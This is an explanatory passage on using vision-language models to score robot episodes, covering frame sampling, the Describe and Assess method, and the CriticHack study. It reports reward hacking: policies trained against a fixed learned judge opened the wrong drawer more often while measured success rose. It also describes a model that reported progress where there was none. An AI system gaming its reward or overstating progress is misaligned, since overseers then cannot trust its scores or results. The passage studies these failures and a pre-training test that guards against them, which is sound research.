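The figures also assume that the model processes every frame, but Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, according to Google's *Video understanding*. If the camera records 20 frames per second, the two-button episode lasts 10 seconds and the model receives about 10 of the episode's 200 frames. Each button contact lasts half a second, so it has an even chance of falling between two samples.

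### Scoring every moment after the episode

A program can also collect the whole episode first and then score all its moments together. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) do this in *D&A* with a method called Describe and Assess, which needs no training on robot data. A vision-language model first lists the objects in the scene. It then describes each sampled frame without the task instruction in its input, so that it doesn't assume the robot succeeded. Finally, the model receives the instruction and the descriptions, writes down what success would look like, and scores each frame's progress as a percentage. The program usually samples about 8 frames and fills in the scores between them with straight lines.

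Memmel and colleagues withhold the instruction because models given it tend to report progress where there is none. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt but asked it to score the robot on unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames.

The method costs much less than scoring every prefix. Over 567 episodes, it used an average of 7,000 to 11,000 tokens and cost 1.5 to 6 cents per episode, depending on the model. Scoring an episode took 24 to 58 seconds, which is too slow to guide the robot during an attempt but fast enough for training between attempts.

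Each score also uses later frames, whereas F(t) uses only the first t. The later frames can correct a mistake, for example if an apparent press turns out to have had no effect. For the buttons, 8 frames can easily miss a contact, and the straight lines spread the credit for a press over all the frames in between.

The prompt also defines success by how the scene would look once the task is complete, but two buttons that spring back look the same whichever is pressed first. The descriptions list the robot's actions in sequence, so a prompt about the sequence could use them. Memmel and colleagues did not test this. Their benchmarks check whether the scores rank better attempts above worse ones.

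In training, the method worked well on a task with a visible result. A robot that was supposed to put fruit in a bowl kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of training on the scores, it succeeded every time. This training used the progress score itself as the reward at each moment, which can encourage an agent to linger near the end. For learning from recorded episodes, Memmel and colleagues used the change in the score, r_t − r_(t−1), which adds up to the final score.

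### When a good filter is a bad teacher

A judge accurate enough to sort recorded episodes may still be unsafe to train against. Liang and colleagues note that selecting episodes only requires the judge to rank them correctly, while training exposes its errors to a policy optimized for high scores. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of green-then-red episodes. If it filters a fixed collection with equal numbers of both orders, about one in twenty of the episodes it keeps will have the wrong order. If an agent trains on its verdicts, the agent can learn what the wrongly approved episodes have in common and produce more of them.

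In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that this kind of damage can occur while the success rate rises. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The training used scores from Robometer, a model built to judge robot videos, and Robometer's weights stayed fixed. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. But the share of episodes in which the robot failed and instead opened the upper drawer further also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

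The result also held on a physical robot. In 120 trials for each reward, the robot opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure and 8.3% before training. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect in simulation.

Robometer passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

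The explanation rests on a formula for training that rewards high scores and penalises departures from the initial policy. If π_0(τ) is the probability of episode τ before training and r(τ) its score, the ideal result is

π(τ) ∝ π_0(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, a type of episode becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all episodes. It doesn't have to score as high as a success. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, a little below the 0.64 for successes but far above the overall average of 0.32, so both became more common.

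The same can happen with step order. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to the right order, 0.5 to the wrong one and 0.1 to everything else. The table applies the formula to an agent that rarely completes both presses.

| | Red, green | Green, red | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of episodes before training | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Weak optimisation (1/β = 2) | 32.6% | 14.7% | 52.7% |
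| Strong optimisation (1/β = 10) | 97.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% |

At first, the wrong order becomes more common, even though the judge scores it far below the right one, because it replaces episodes that score even lower. It declines only after the average score rises above 0.5. If the judge gave both orders the same score, they would stay equally common no matter how strong the optimisation was.

Luo and colleagues turn this rule into a test that an engineer can run before training. The engineer records episodes from the initial policy, labels their outcomes, scores them with the judge, and checks whether the dangerous failures score above the episodes they could replace. The test took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies, and seven of them were made before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube while a similar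 cube stood nearby. The test predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the rate at which it did so rose from 20% to 69%.

The labels for step order are right order, wrong order and anything else. An initial policy may almost never complete both presses, which would leave too few wrong-order episodes to score. Swapping the halves of correct episodes can produce more wrong-order ones.

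Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward in simulation. After each episode, they returned every object that the instruction does not name to its initial position, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new frames. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little, and the rise in wrong-drawer failures disappeared. This repair cannot help with the two buttons. The instruction names both, so neither would be reset, and the new frames would show the same presses in the same wrong order.
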